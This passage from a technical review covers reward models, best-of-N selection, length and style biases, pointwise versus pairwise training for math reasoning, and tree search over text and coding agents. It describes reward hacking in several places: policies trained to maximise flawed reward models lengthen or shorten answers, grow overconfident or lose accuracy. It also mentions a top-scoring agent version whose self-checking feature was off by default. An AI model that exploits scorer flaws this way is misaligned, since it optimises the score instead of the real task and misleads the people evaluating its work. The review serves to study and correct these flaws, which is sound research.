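Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning, which trains the policy itself to get higher scores. Their fitted curve for this case is R(d) = d(α − β ln d). Suppose developers split the training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

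k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd · ln k.

Retraining over k rounds adds βd · ln k, so each fourfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 1.4βd. In this calculation, retraining changes only the part of the curve that β describes and leaves α unchanged. Gao and colleagues think that ordinary random error shows up in α.

This is a prediction from a formula, and they did not test it experimentally. The formula cannot hold for very large k, because the predicted gains would grow without limit. The closest measured result in the previous cases is from the robot planner, where labels on the planner's own behaviour worked better than any other repair. New labels from human annotators can correct the reward model's errors in copying their judgment, but these labels repeat any mistake that the annotators keep making.

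### Whether best-of-N is suboptimal

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N is a good way to use an imperfect reward model. Sriraman and Block describe a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues, which assumes that the reward model's scores have a small mean squared error on the policy's usual answers. Huang and colleagues judged a search by the average true reward of the answers it chooses, and proved that best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable result, even with the best N. They also proposed a more complicated method that keeps the chosen answers closer to the policy's usual ones. They proved that this method is optimal by the same measure and that larger samples don't make it worse.

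Sriraman and Block instead judge a search by its *win rate*, the chance that its answer is truly better than a random answer from the policy, with a tie counting as half a win. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the share of random answer pairs it puts in the wrong order. Under these assumptions, they prove that no method using the same samples and scores can guarantee a substantially higher win rate than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They also show that Huang and colleagues' method can do much worse by this measure.

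The two results are compatible because rare, terrible answers can affect an average much more than a win rate. Suppose typical answers are worth between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and a search returns an answer worth 0.95 in 99% of cases and one worth −100 in the other 1%. Its win rate against a random answer is 94%, but its average reward is −0.06, compared with 0.5 for a random answer. A terrible answer loses only one comparison, however low its reward, but it can lower the average without limit. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare answers with a large effect on average reward, and such answers hardly change the win rate.

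For answers that are simply right or wrong, the disagreement disappears. If the search is correct with probability p and a random answer with probability p₀, the win rate is

p(1 − p₀) + ½[p·p₀ + (1 − p)(1 − p₀)] = ½ + (p − p₀)/2.

The win rate then rises linearly with accuracy, so the same method is best by both measures. Sriraman and Block note that Huang and colleagues also found best-of-N optimal in this case if N is well chosen.

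Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural measure for open-ended answers, because developers train and test reward models on comparisons and never observe a true numerical reward. Their argument is reasonable for choosing between two drafts of an essay, but less convincing for medical advice, where one dangerous answer can matter more than many small improvements.

Their guarantee is also weak for today's reward models. It limits the loss from the reward model's errors to roughly N · ε · ln(1/ε), ignoring a constant factor, where ε is the fraction of pairs the model misorders. If a model misorders 10% of pairs, the limit is already 2.3 at N = 10, although a win rate can never fall by more than 1. A limit of about 0.1 at N = 16 requires a model that misorders only about one pair in a thousand. The theorem compares methods under the worst possible errors, so it can't explain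 why best-of-N works well with much less accurate reward models. This success suggests that real reward models' errors are usually less concentrated among the top-scoring answers than the worst case allows.

According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the more complicated method in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, either giving better answers or needing fewer samples. In both analyses, best-of-N can get worse when N is too large, so its advantage depends on having a way to choose N.

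## Answer length and style as features that reward models overvalue

A reward model can give bad answers its highest scores, partly because it overvalues length, formatting or a confident tone. Researchers have studied length most because it is the easiest of these to measure.

### How length enters the score

Suppose the longer answer is preferred in a fraction p of the training pairs. A very simple reward model might use only which answer is longer, adding w to that answer's score. It then predicts that the longer answer is preferred with probability σ(w), where σ is the logistic function. The loss is smallest when this probability equals p, so training moves w until σ(w) = p. If p is above one half, w is positive and the model gives longer answers higher scores. For p = 60%, w is about 0.41.

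This calculation is the same whether annotators like length itself or like better answers, which tend to be longer. In the second case, a network that measured quality perfectly would give length no weight, because length would add no information. Real networks measure quality imperfectly, so length improves their predictions of which answer people preferred.

Even a small weight on length can greatly affect a search. Suppose a model's score is an answer's true quality plus 0.1 points for every 100 words. Suppose also that quality and length are independent in the labelled pairs, with standard deviations of 1 point and 100 words. The model then ranks 1 − arctan(0.1)/π, or 97%, of the pairs correctly. The pairs it gets wrong are nearly tied in quality, so annotators would disagree about them, and a held-out test would show an even smaller loss of accuracy.

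Suppose best-of-100 uses this model on a single question, and the candidates have a standard deviation of 0.1 points in quality and 300 words in length. Length then contributes three times as much spread to the scores as quality does. On average, the winner is about 710 words longer than a typical candidate but only 0.08 points better, whereas a perfect scorer would have gained 0.25 points. If every extra 100 words also lowers quality by 0.02 points, the winner is on average 0.04 points worse than a random answer, and the gap grows with N.

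### How much of the reward gain came from length

Early open reward models strongly favored longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to score higher on such reward models. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and compared scores before and after training within each group.

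| Dataset and source of labels | Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | Correlation between length and score | Share of the reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, human choices | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| Conversations, synthetic labels | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The correlations are for sets of eight answers to the same prompt. The 2% figure is uncertain because training lengthened the answers to web questions so much that few were the same length as before. When a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%.

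Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a reward based only on length. Language-model judges preferred these models' answers to the original model's 56% of the time on web questions and 64% on conversations, compared with 58% and 63% for models trained with the learned reward. The judges may have favoured long answers themselves, but this can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons on these datasets, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained models.

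The web questions had the weakest length trend in their labels but the strongest correlation between length and score. Even a small weight on length can dominate the score if the model has learned little about quality. This reward model ordered only 61.5% of unseen pairs correctly, not much better than always choosing the longer answer. The two answers in most of its training pairs had nearly equal scores, and its confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong.

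### Errors in the labels and errors of the model

A length bias can come from the labels or from the model. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that predicts 60% has copied an error in the labels. If it predicts 80%, it has also overgeneralized from its training pairs.

To measure the effect of style on the labels, researchers can add it to the Bradley–Terry model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this for a French website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers:

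P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·(style of A − style of B)).

Here β is a chatbot's general strength, and γ is the weight on a feature such as length. The estimate of γ shows whether a chatbot's longer answers win more votes than expected from its strength. A positive γ doesn't prove that voters like length itself, because the longer answers may have been better.

People don't always prefer longer answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no clear difference in average length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected. However, the answers were limited to 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

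Benchmarks can test whether style misleads a reward model. *RM-Bench* (2024) gives each prompt three good answers and three bad ones. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each set has a concise answer, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with formatting. The hard comparisons pair a good answer with a bad one in a more elaborate style. Nearly 40 reward models scored close to chance on these. The result doesn't show whether the models misjudged what people prefer or correctly predicted that people would choose the more elaborate answer.

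*BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test closer to human preferences, built from real votes in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the other and with at least as much formatting. A reward model that picks the longer answer disagrees with the voter, but that doesn't always mean the model is flawed. If voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else predicts their choice, a model predicts best by always picking the longer answer. It would still be wrong on every pair in this test, which draws only from the other 40% of votes.

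### Newer reward models

Developers have reduced the bias towards long answers, sometimes so much that they reversed it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, it compared a wrong answer with a short correct answer and with a wordier version of the same correct answer. The wrong answers and the short correct answers averaged about 180 words, and the wordy ones averaged 477.

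The oldest model usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often chose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. A fixed deduction for length would reduce the oldest model's bias but worsen the newer models' bias.

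Some of these models' style biases were larger than their length biases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also treats the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages as features that reward models can exploit.

### What each repair can fix

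| Repair | If people overvalue length | If the model overgeneralizes |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing training pairs by length | Removes the trend, along with any part that reflects quality | May not help |
| New human comparisons of the answers search selects | Repeats the error | Can correct it |
| Subtracting the length trend from the scores | Removes it on average | Removes it on average, but not necessarily for each prompt |
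| Labels based on checked answers | Avoids it | Corrects it if the checked answers include cases where length misleads |

Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data by dropping pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On technical questions, this lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to −0.09. A language model trained with the new scores wrote shorter answers, which judges preferred to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. On web questions, balancing removed the correlation but also cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On conversations, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model still favoured long answers despite the balanced data.

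A different change to the training data preserved accuracy better. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the worse answer came from another question, which trains the model to favor relevant answers. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy on any of the three datasets.

Other methods leave the training pairs unchanged. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the trend between length and score from a batch of scored answers and subtracts it from the scores. This can remove the trend across a mixture of prompts but leave one among the answers to a single prompt, which are the answers best-of-N selects from.

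Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's internal activations. They found a direction that represents wordiness by subtracting the model's average activation on short correct answers from its average on wordy ones, then removed that direction from each answer's activation before scoring it. With 64 candidates per prompt, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general questions, a better result than subtracting the overall trend. On mathematics problems, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of best-of-64 rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias was a small part of what limited the search on these problems.

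Repairing one bias can make another worse. Suppose length, confident tone and quality independently affect the scores of 100 candidates, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points. The highest-scoring candidate then gets, on average, about 0.27 extra points for its tone. If a developer removes the effect of length, this rises to about 0.45, because tone now accounts for more of the differences between scores.

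Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed something similar in reinforcement learning when they trained a small language model against a recent reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty made answers shorter, but it also made them more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

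Tests on a fixed set of answers can fail to show that a repair has shifted a reward model's bias rather than removed it, because training or search can lead to answers outside that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests cannot always distinguish a shifted bias from a successful repair, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift. They recommend running best-of-N or reinforcement learning with the repaired model and measuring several features of the resulting answers, including confidence and agreement with the user.

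### Length bias without human preferences

A value network can also learn to rely on a misleading feature if its training data include too few cases where doing so leads to a loss. KataGo's network did this with rings of stones.

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a length bias in a value network that predicts whether a language model's answer to a mathematics problem will be correct. The network's training labels came from a program that checks final answers, with no human judgment or pairwise training.

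This network favoured short answers. Among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, the correlation between length and score was −0.43. Yet its scores were fairly close to the success rates for both the shortest and longest answers. The shortest tenth of answers averaged a score of 0.88 and were correct 92% of the time, while those at the length limit averaged 0.13 and were correct 14% of the time.

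Long answers were wrong more often, so a value network that can't fully judge the reasoning makes better predictions by using length. Much of this trend probably arises because harder problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Among attempts at the same problem, choosing the shorter one picked out the correct answer only 58% of the time. Pointwise training includes differences between problems, so the network may learn a trend across problems and wrongly apply it when comparing answers to the same problem. Training on comparisons between answers to the same problem doesn't have this weakness.

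The bias became harmful when Li and colleagues froze the network and trained the language model to maximize its score. Within 100 steps, answers became 73% shorter and accuracy on test problems fell by 17 percentage points. The average score went from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it. Shortening an answer didn't make it correct, so the relationship between length and correctness that the network had learned no longer held.

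Li and colleagues corrected the scores for length separately among correct and wrong answers. Training directly on the corrected scores still changed answer length. They solved this by giving a reward of 1 to every answer above a cutoff and 0 to the rest, so raising a score further above the cutoff brought no extra reward. Accuracy then stayed close to that of a model trained on the checked answers. A cutoff would be less useful for best-of-N, because all the candidates above it would tie.

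Other networks trained on correctness favour longer text. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied scorers trained pointwise on labels of correct and incorrect steps in mathematical solutions. Rewriting a step in more words, without changing its meaning, tended to raise its score. Zheng and colleagues trained a second network to estimate this effect and combined it with a length penalty. In best-of-16 selection among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter language model, the combination raised accuracy on one set of problems from 44.8% to 49.2% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 to 313 tokens. The length penalty alone left accuracy at 44.8%, so most of the gain came from correcting something other than the number of tokens.

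### Ratings in place of comparisons

These results show that a length bias requires neither a pairwise loss nor human labels. A reward model can also learn pointwise from human ratings, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, but there is little reason to expect this to remove the bias. If the network's final layer includes length as one of its features, squared error is smallest when

average of (score − rating) · length = 0.

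On the training data, the scores therefore reproduce whatever linear trend with length the ratings have. Similarly, when the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, the scores correctly predict how much longer preferred answers are than rejected ones, on average, in the training data.

In the available measurements, training a reward model on separate ratings for qualities such as verbosity is not enough to stop it from overvaluing length. RM-Bench tested a 340-billion-parameter model trained to rate correctness and verbosity separately. The model kept the two apart in simpler cases but had trouble telling good answers from bad ones in mathematics and programming. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a model trained by regression on 19 kinds of rating, including verbosity. That model still uses a separate correction for the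 correlation between verbosity and the other ratings.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four models on ratings alone, which scored between 50% and 57% on RM-Bench. Training on comparisons as well raised the scores to between 54% and 64%, though it also gave the models more training data. The scores don't isolate length bias, because they cover all of RM-Bench's comparisons, including those in which style doesn't mislead. But they provide no evidence that ratings protect against misleading style.

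How judges give their labels may matter more than the loss. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features sway language-model judges more when the judges compare two answers than when they score each one separately. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found that separate scores worked better on answers designed to mislead the judge, but comparisons worked better on an ordinary set of answers. Both studies tested language models, so people may behave differently. When Bansal and colleagues had people rate and compare the same answers, the ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of cases, counting ties as a separate result. Switching from comparisons to ratings therefore changes the labels as well as the loss.

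Researchers could test whether the training loss causes the length bias by turning one set of human ratings into comparisons, training one model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, and measuring how strongly length affects each model's scores for many answers to the same prompt. If the two models had the same bias, the loss would not be responsible. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes both ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers, which would allow a further test of whether people favour length more when they compare answers than when they rate them.

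## Mathematical reasoning: pairwise and pointwise training on the same labels

A computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem without human judgment. Researchers can use the same correctness labels either as numerical targets or as comparisons, which changes the loss but not the source of the labels. Tesauro came close to this when he compared the two losses in backgammon, but he also changed the network's inputs and size.

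### Scorers trained on correct answers

An early experiment showed that search can exploit a scorer's errors even when the scorer was trained on objectively correct labels. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K. They trained a second network, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution reached the correct answer. When they used the verifier to select the highest-scoring of N solutions to each new problem, accuracy rose until N was about 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that larger searches were finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

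Some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. These were labeled correct in the verifier's training data, but they also counted as correct on the test, so they can't explain the decline. The labels matched the true objective exactly, and the errors came from the network. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions. With 3,200 solutions, a vote among the top 30 or so worked best.

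Scorers that guide a search step by step have similar problems. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters for Reasoning*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a scorer trained on how often each partial solution led to a correct answer. On easy problems, larger searches made the results worse. Some high-scoring solutions were only one or two steps long, and others ended in repetitive steps that added nothing.

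A guided search can also discard every correct path. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that guided search beat independent sampling when both drew few solutions, but did worse when they drew many. If a search has a 5% chance at each step of dropping its last correct partial solution, it has about a 40% chance of losing all of them within ten steps. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it scores only finished solutions.

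### Success rates as targets or as pairs

Researchers label individual steps by having a language model continue from each step many times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. A pointwise scorer learns to predict this success rate. For pairwise training, researchers take two possible next steps from the same partial solution and label the one with the higher rate as better.

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared pairwise and pointwise training for a scorer that guides MCTS. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case where pairwise training gave more accurate mathematical reasoning than regression on the success rates. Guan and colleagues argue that the rates are too noisy to serve as exact targets but can still separate good steps from bad ones.

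For example, suppose two steps have true success rates of 75% and 25%, and the model tries each one eight times. Each measured rate is typically off by about 15 percentage points, but the better step still measures higher 97% of the time, and the worse step does so less than 1% of the time. This doesn't necessarily make pairwise training better, because regression averages out the noise over many similar steps. AlphaGo's value network learned from single game results, which are even noisier.

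Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (*MASPRM*, 2025) ran a broader comparison on teams of language-model agents. On mathematics problems, one agent extracts the facts, another plans, a third calculates and a fourth checks the result. The researchers ran 40 passes of MCTS on each training problem and scored each message by the average result of the passes through it, counting a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. They trained scorers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on these averages, either by regression or on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each scorer guided a new tree search.

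| Test | 1.5B, regression | 1.5B, pairs | 7B, regression | 7B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.5 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 82.9 |
| MATH, competition problems | 44.1 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 67.6 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| LogiQA, logic puzzles | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 45.5 |

Pairwise training did better in all eight comparisons, but five of the gaps are 1.2 points or less, which could be chance with test sets of 651 to 2,000 problems. The 9.6-point gap on GSM8K is too large to be chance. The loss may not explain all of it, though, because the two kinds of scorer trained on different selections from the same search trees. The pairs contrasted the highest-valued messages with the lowest-valued ones, with at most eight pairs per tree, while the regression data contained every step of the completed solutions.

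Yazdani and colleagues also trained a scorer only on complete solutions. In the same tree search, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 68.4% on GSM8K, 14.5 points below the pairwise step scorer. The regression step scorer beat the complete-solution scorer by 4.9 points, so about a third of the pairwise step scorer's lead remains without pairwise training. When choosing among five finished answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter complete-solution scorer matched or slightly outperformed the pairwise step scorer.

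Pairwise training has also worked for scoring whole solutions. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. These verifiers were better at selecting correct solutions than conventional ones, which learn to classify each solution separately. But they also computed the score differently, using the probability that a language model gives the solution instead of a separate output, so their advantage can't be credited to the loss alone.

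### Comparing steps from different branches

A scorer trained on pairs of next steps from the same partial solution may not score different branches on the same scale, but greedy search compares only the next steps from its current position. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a pairwise scorer to choose the best of five candidates at each step. This raised a language model's accuracy from 78.5% to 86.2% on GSM8K and from 31.2% to 38.6% on MATH. They trained the scorer only on pairs whose success rates differed by more than 0.7, so these gains did not require training on closer pairs.

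A *beam search* keeps several partial solutions at once, so it has to compare steps from different branches. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much this matters. They trained a scorer by regression on values from MCTS, and then with a ranking loss that pushes the score of the better of two next steps above the other's by at least a fixed margin. They also trained versions with only one of the two losses.

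The search samples five next steps for each partial solution and keeps the highest-scoring results. If it keeps one, all five candidates continue the same partial solution, whereas if it keeps three, it compares 15 candidates from three partial solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on GaoKao2023, a harder set of problems from outside the training data.

| Training | GSM8K, keeping 1 | GSM8K, keeping 3 | GaoKao2023, keeping 1 | GaoKao2023, keeping 3 |
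|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and ranking | 85.9% | 86.5% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Regression only | 85.4% | 85.2% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Ranking only | 83.8% | 82.1% | 52.2% | 45.7% |

On GaoKao2023, the ranking-only scorer beat the regression-only scorer when the search kept one partial solution, but lost by 6.5 points when it kept three. The wider search made the ranking-only scorer worse on both sets of problems. On MATH, the wider search reached 56.7% with ranking alone and 67.2% with both losses. This would be expected if the ranking loss doesn't determine the level of each branch's score. Using both losses gave the best result in every column, which suggests they contribute different information.

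Yazdani and colleagues got a different result from the same kind of search. Their 7-billion-parameter scorer was trained only on comparisons between alternative next messages, yet keeping three partial solutions instead of one improved accuracy on all four tests. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.5%. With the smaller scorer, accuracy rose on three tests and fell by 1.3 points on MATH.

A network can still learn reasonable levels from a ranking loss. If it learns from one pair that an arithmetic error makes a step worse, it may also give a low score to a step with the same error in another branch. The agent teams also took only three or four turns per problem, which gave the levels of different branches less opportunity to diverge. The two experiments used different networks, ranking losses and tasks, so they don't show which difference was responsible.

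### What a problem's difficulty does to each loss

Lee and colleagues analysed when each kind of training works better. They assume that the reward of answer a to prompt x is

f(x, a) + b(x) + noise.

Here f is the part the scorer can learn, and b(x) raises or lowers the reward of every answer to the same prompt equally. The difficulty of a mathematics problem has this effect, because all solutions to a hard problem are less likely to succeed. Choosing the best answer to a prompt requires only f. Lee and colleagues compare regression on the rewards with regression on the differences between rewards for the same prompt, where b(x) cancels out. Both use squared error.

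The b(x) term can make a pointwise scorer rank solutions incorrectly. Suppose the scorer can use only the number of steps in a solution. An easy problem has solutions of one and two steps, which succeed 80% and 90% of the time. A hard problem has solutions of four and five steps, which succeed 20% and 30% of the time. Each extra step adds 10 points within a problem, but the best-fitting straight line through all four solutions falls by 17 points per step. The pointwise scorer therefore gives the shorter solution to each problem a higher score, even though the longer one succeeds more often. Training on differences between solutions to the same problem gives the correct slope of +10 points per step.

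The two losses are closely related. For a prompt with n answers, let e_j be the scorer's error on answer j and ē the average of these errors. Then

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē².

The left side is the pointwise loss. The first term on the right is proportional to the average squared error over all pairs of answers, so difference training minimizes that term and ignores ē², the error in the prompt's overall level. If the levels mostly reflect b(x), fitting them moves the scorer away from f, but if they reflect f, difference training loses useful information.

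Lee and colleagues prove a limit on the error of each method. For pointwise training, the limit includes a term for the part of b(x) that the scorer cannot represent, and this term doesn't shrink as the data grows. The limit for difference training has no such term. They also construct a case where, given enough prompts, difference training almost certainly finds the best answers and pointwise training doesn't. But when the scorer can represent the rewards exactly, the extra term disappears, and either method can have the smaller error. b(x) should therefore cause less error in a large neural network that recognizes hard problems than in a simple scorer.

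Difference training has trouble when the answers to a prompt rarely differ in the way that matters. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt. There are two types of answer, and the better type depends on the prompt. Each prompt usually produces one type. If each answer has a 2% chance of being the other type, about 15% of prompts have both types among their eight answers. The remaining prompts provide no comparison between the types, but their overall levels still show how well each type does on different prompts.

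The table shows how much more true reward pointwise training lost than difference training, so a negative number means pointwise training did better. The size of b(x) is given relative to the typical size of f.

| Chance of the rarer type | No b(x) | b(x) half as large as f | b(x) twice as large as f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |

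Pointwise training was much better only when the rarer type never appeared, so no pair could compare the two types. When the rarer type had a 2% chance of appearing, that advantage almost vanished, and even a modest b(x) made pointwise training worse than difference training. This suggests that difference training is the safer choice when the data contain at least some of the comparisons that matter, although the simulation used simple linear scorers.

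A developer often won't know how large b(x) is, so Lee and colleagues also trained on a weighted mixture of the two losses. They chose the weight by how well the scorer predicted reward differences on held-out prompts. The mixture performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods whenever both types of answer appeared. It failed when the rarer type never appeared, because the held-out differences didn't include the missing comparison either.

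### Selecting answers and searching trees

Lee and colleagues then tested the two losses on real answers. They collected 1,000 prompts, including conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems, and had a language model write 1,000 answers to each. Existing reward models supplied the true scores. The researchers trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and used the scorers to pick the best answer to each of the other 200.

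With at least 64 labelled answers per training prompt, difference training did better for all three reward models tested. With 512, it reduced the gap between the chosen answer and the best available one by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage.

The choice of reward models may have favoured difference training. Two of the three were trained on comparisons, so their scores can contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which differencing removes. But the largest improvement came with the third, which was trained mainly on ratings, so this can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also doesn't show whether the chosen answers were correct, because the same reward model supplied the training scores and scored the results.

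In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 problems from American mathematics competitions and used MCTS to estimate how often each possible next step led to a correct answer. They trained one scorer to predict these rates (pointwise) and another on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss (pairwise), then used each to guide a new tree search on 100 test problems. With a linear scorer, pairwise training solved 16% of the problems and pointwise training 15%. With a small neural network, pairwise training solved 13% and pointwise training 10%.

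These gaps amount to one problem and three problems. The strongest result these totals allow is that the pairwise network solved everything the pointwise one did, plus three more. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, one of them would solve all three of those extra problems a quarter of the time by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 13% would require about 1,800 separate test problems for each method. Lee and colleagues also ran each search with only one random seed. The linear scorers outperformed the neural networks under both losses, by 3 and 5 points, so the choice between linear and neural scorers made at least as much difference as the loss.

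### Ratings and preferences from the same people

The evidence from human labels is also mixed. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same answers from HelpSteer2-Preference, using ratings for the pointwise loss and comparisons for the pairwise loss. They tested the models on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
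| Bradley–Terry, strong preferences weighted more | 92.7% |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

The two Bradley–Terry versions differ by 1.2 points, nearly the gap between the standard version and regression. Regression did better at telling good chat answers from very good ones, while standard Bradley–Terry training did better on mathematics and programming. Using both losses worked best, as it did for the step scorers of Chen and colleagues. Further adjusting the combined model's weights raised its accuracy to 94.1%.

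Wang and colleagues had also trained Bradley–Terry models on comparisons derived from the ratings, which would have kept the labels the same, but these models were weaker. Ratings don't record small differences that people notice when they compare answers. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating.

The starting model can matter more than the loss. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 language models on these ratings and, separately, on the preferences. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved RewardBench results by 3% to 14%.

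Their pointwise models also used some pairwise information. Each predicted several ratings, such as correctness and verbosity, and the researchers combined these into a single score using the weights that best matched a set of human preferences. RewardBench tests fixed pairs of answers, so neither study shows which loss holds up better under search.

### Why tree search was hard for text

Few of the leading language models of early 2025 used an AlphaZero-style tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an attempt that DeepSeek abandoned. The researchers divided answers into steps, searched over the steps with MCTS guided by a value network, and trained on the results, intending to repeat the process.

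They describe two main obstacles. The first is that text has far more possible continuations than a board game. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even ten tokens allow 10^50 sequences, compared with about 10^24 sequences of ten moves in Go. Limiting the continuations from each point made the search manageable but could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. The second is that the value network was hard to train well enough to judge individual steps. Since it guided every step of the search, its errors also affected the data for the next round.

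DeepSeek concluded that tree search could help a trained model answer questions but that using it for repeated self-improvement remained difficult. Instead, it trained its reasoning model directly on checked answers. It also avoided neural reward models in that training because it expected the language model to learn to exploit them.

rStar-Math, published in the same month, did complete four rounds of search and retraining with small language models. It made its labels more reliable by having the model write each step partly as computer code and discarding steps whose code failed to run.

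Later systems have made the tree smaller by searching over larger pieces of text. In experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, each move is an agent's entire message, and the search considers at most three messages at each point, so four turns allow at most 81 complete conversations. They trained their scorer once, on a finished set of search results, which avoided the repeated training that DeepSeek found difficult.

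Even these small trees are slow to search. On the researchers' hardware, an agent took about 19 seconds to write a message, while the scorer took 0.16 seconds to rate it. Ten passes of tree search on one GSM8K problem took about 11 minutes. A language-model search therefore averages over far fewer leaves than a Go program, which can evaluate thousands of positions per move.

### Searching over programs with a judge

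A search can also treat a whole computer program as a single node. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) does this with coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and test software. At each step, a language model edits one version of the agent to create a new one. Testing every version thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so a second language model judges each new version by comparing its code with that of up to ten of the best existing versions, without seeing any test results.

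Fu and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry strength to each version from its wins and losses. This resembles a chess rating more than a reward model. The search picks version i for further editing with probability proportional to

exp(−α·r_judge − β·r_test − η·ln(1 + v)),

where r_judge and r_test are the version's ranks by the judge and by a short test, with 1 as the best, and v is the number of times the search has already edited it. The constants α, β and η set the weight of each part. The search therefore uses only the order of the Bradley–Terry strengths.

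Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The search tested versions on 50 of them, and Fu and colleagues then ran the selected versions three times on all 89.

| Version | Score during search | Average of three full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 28% | 29.2% |
| Judge's first choice | 36% | 36.7% |
| Highest test score, search with judge | 38% | 28.1% |
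| Highest test score, search without judge | 38% | 29.2% |

The versions with the highest test scores were no better than the starting version, as the winner's curse predicts. If 30 versions all had a true success rate of 29.2%, chance alone could raise the highest score on 50 tasks to as much as 42%. Luck on the test didn't affect the judge's comparisons, so the score of its first choice was less likely to be inflated. The outcome labels were correct, but there were too few of them to identify the best version as well as a judge's opinion of the code did.

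One of the top-scoring versions mainly added a feature that checked the agent's work, but the feature was off by default. The judge noticed this in the code and also found a serious flaw in how the version ran commands.

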